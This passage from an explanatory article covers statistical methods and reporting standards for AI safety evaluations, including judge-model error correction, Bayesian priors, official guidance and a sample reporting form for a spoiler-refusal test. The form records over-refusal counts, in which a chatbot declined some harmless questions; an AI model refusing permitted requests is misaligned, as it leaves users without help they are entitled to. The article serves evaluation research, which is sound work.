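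These models have no level for judges, but an evaluator could add one. The model would estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each setting from the human labels, and the probability of a flag would depend on these and on the true spoiler probability. The estimated effect of reasoning would then reflect uncertainty about the judge.

Researchers disagree about how well this kind of Bayesian model works on small samples. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it even for fewer than 20 results per evaluation, while Arawjo considers small evaluations hard to fit. Both can be right, because the model gives stable estimates from little data partly by relying on its priors. When Luettgau and colleagues compare two language models, their prior implies differences of only about 0.1 in log-odds. This hardly matters with thousands of responses, but in a study of 600 prompts it could considerably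 shrink the estimate of a larger change, such as a fall from 12% to 8% (0.45 in log-odds). Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before fitting the model.

Under one proposed rule, two models count as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This is risky for safety claims because a model that fails 3 of 25 prompts has a failure rate interval of roughly 4% to 30%, which would contain the intervals of many safer and less safe models. Setting an equivalence margin in advance avoids this problem.

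*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, applied a related method to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It can also show whether to add prompts or repeats. On two tasks with average scores of about 83%, the models answered repeated table questions more consistently than repeated logic questions, but their scores varied more between table questions than between logic questions. Extra questions would therefore help more on the table task, and extra repeats would help more on the logic task.

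*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also favours hierarchical models. When the amount of data varied, their estimates of the effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole groups. Stable estimates can still be biased, though, and neither method corrects for a judge's errors unless the evaluator models them.

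### What developers and researchers report now

Most published evaluations give readers much less information. Bean and colleagues' review found that 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, and only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so it does not directly measure current safety research. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that they checked twice, with an average kappa of 0.52.

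Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, presumably the Claude 2 result of four prompts in 328. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials were correlated, which readers need to calculate a reliable interval.

Newer documents can have the same gap, as SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 does for its StrongREJECT rates.

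### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of items, checking judges against human labels on a representative sample, reporting uncertainty, and keeping full logs of the responses and the judge's decisions. Its guidance was written mainly for tests of ability and does not cover refusal tests or measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so a safety evaluator has to adapt it.

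The guidance builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary practices.

In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposed reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also proposed that evaluators state the test's purpose, the methods, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. If a judge model graded the responses, evaluators should say how far people checked its grading.

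The institute also explains what to keep private. Publishing jailbreaks can help attackers, and developers may later train models on published test prompts. A safety team can often withhold the prompts and still publish an ID for each one, its broad topic, and the judge's and labellers' verdicts in each setting. Other researchers could then repeat the paired test and the judge correction.

### A short reporting form

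Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each harm category. Kaur designed it for tests in which one model produces no harmful responses, so it includes quantities that are unnecessary for comparing two settings, such as how often an attack succeeds against a model already known to be unsafe. It has no field for the judge's error rates or for over-refusal. The form below keeps the fields necessary for a small comparison and adds the missing ones, with entries for the clear result.

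| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and rule | Final answer reveals a novel's ending, under the published rule |
| System | Chatbot version, dates, temperature, system prompt, reasoning setting |
| Prompts | 600 random reader requests, one per novel |
| Unit and repeats | Prompt; one response per setting |
| Relation between prompts | Treated as independent; no two share a novel |
| Raw counts | Judge flagged 91 with reasoning off and 55 with it on |
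| Human check | 65 and 26 spoilers among flagged answers; 3 and 1 among 250 passed answers per setting |
| Set in advance | Main test, 4-point difference, 81% power |
| Main result | Fall of 7.2 points, 95% interval 4.5 to 9.8 |
| Over-refusal | 36 and 40 of 400 harmless questions |
| Not tested | Repeated attempts, long conversations, other languages |
| Conflict of interest | The publisher sells the chatbot it tested |
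| Claim supported | The sentence written for the clear result |

### Cost, false precision and small teams

Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At that price, most teams would be unable to afford 600 tasks in several settings. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a way to reduce the cost, which is to stop repeating an item once the model's results on it are consistent. A hierarchical statistical model then combines the results across items that have had different numbers of tries. Stopping early is riskier when harms are rare, because a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response will produce none in ten tries about 90% of the time. The evaluator also has to fix the stopping rule in advance.

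A small team can also test a narrower claim, with one model, one comparison and one kind of harm. If it can run only 100 prompts, it should report the wide interval and call the study a pilot. The international network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize, so the order of cuts suggested for the book-club study is a judgment, not an agreed standard.

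A result reported only as "7.2 points" looks more exact than one reported with an interval of 4.5 to 9.8. But the interval can also make the study look more scientific than it is. It accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, the chatbot's responses and the sampling of human labels, but not for a badly written rule or for readers who change how they ask once they learn that the chatbot refuses. The publisher can round the figures in the summary and state the untested conditions in the same paragraph as the result.

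Statistical requirements could also favour large companies, which can pay for labels and statisticians. But some of this work is free. Reporting counts adds no expense, and free software can choose suitable intervals and tests. Arawjo's package needs only four lines of code to do this for data in a spreadsheet. The Canadian institute also thinks that the amount of disclosure should depend on a system's risks and likely impact, so a book-club chatbot would need less disclosure than a model that could help someone make a weapon.

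For *Mind the GAP*, two independent researchers collected 17,420 usable results from six models, including 3,887 from legitimate requests. They avoided judge errors in their main measure by having software check whether a model had attempted a forbidden action. However, the jailbreak results came from only 42 scenarios, so they are a limited guide to how the models would handle new ones.
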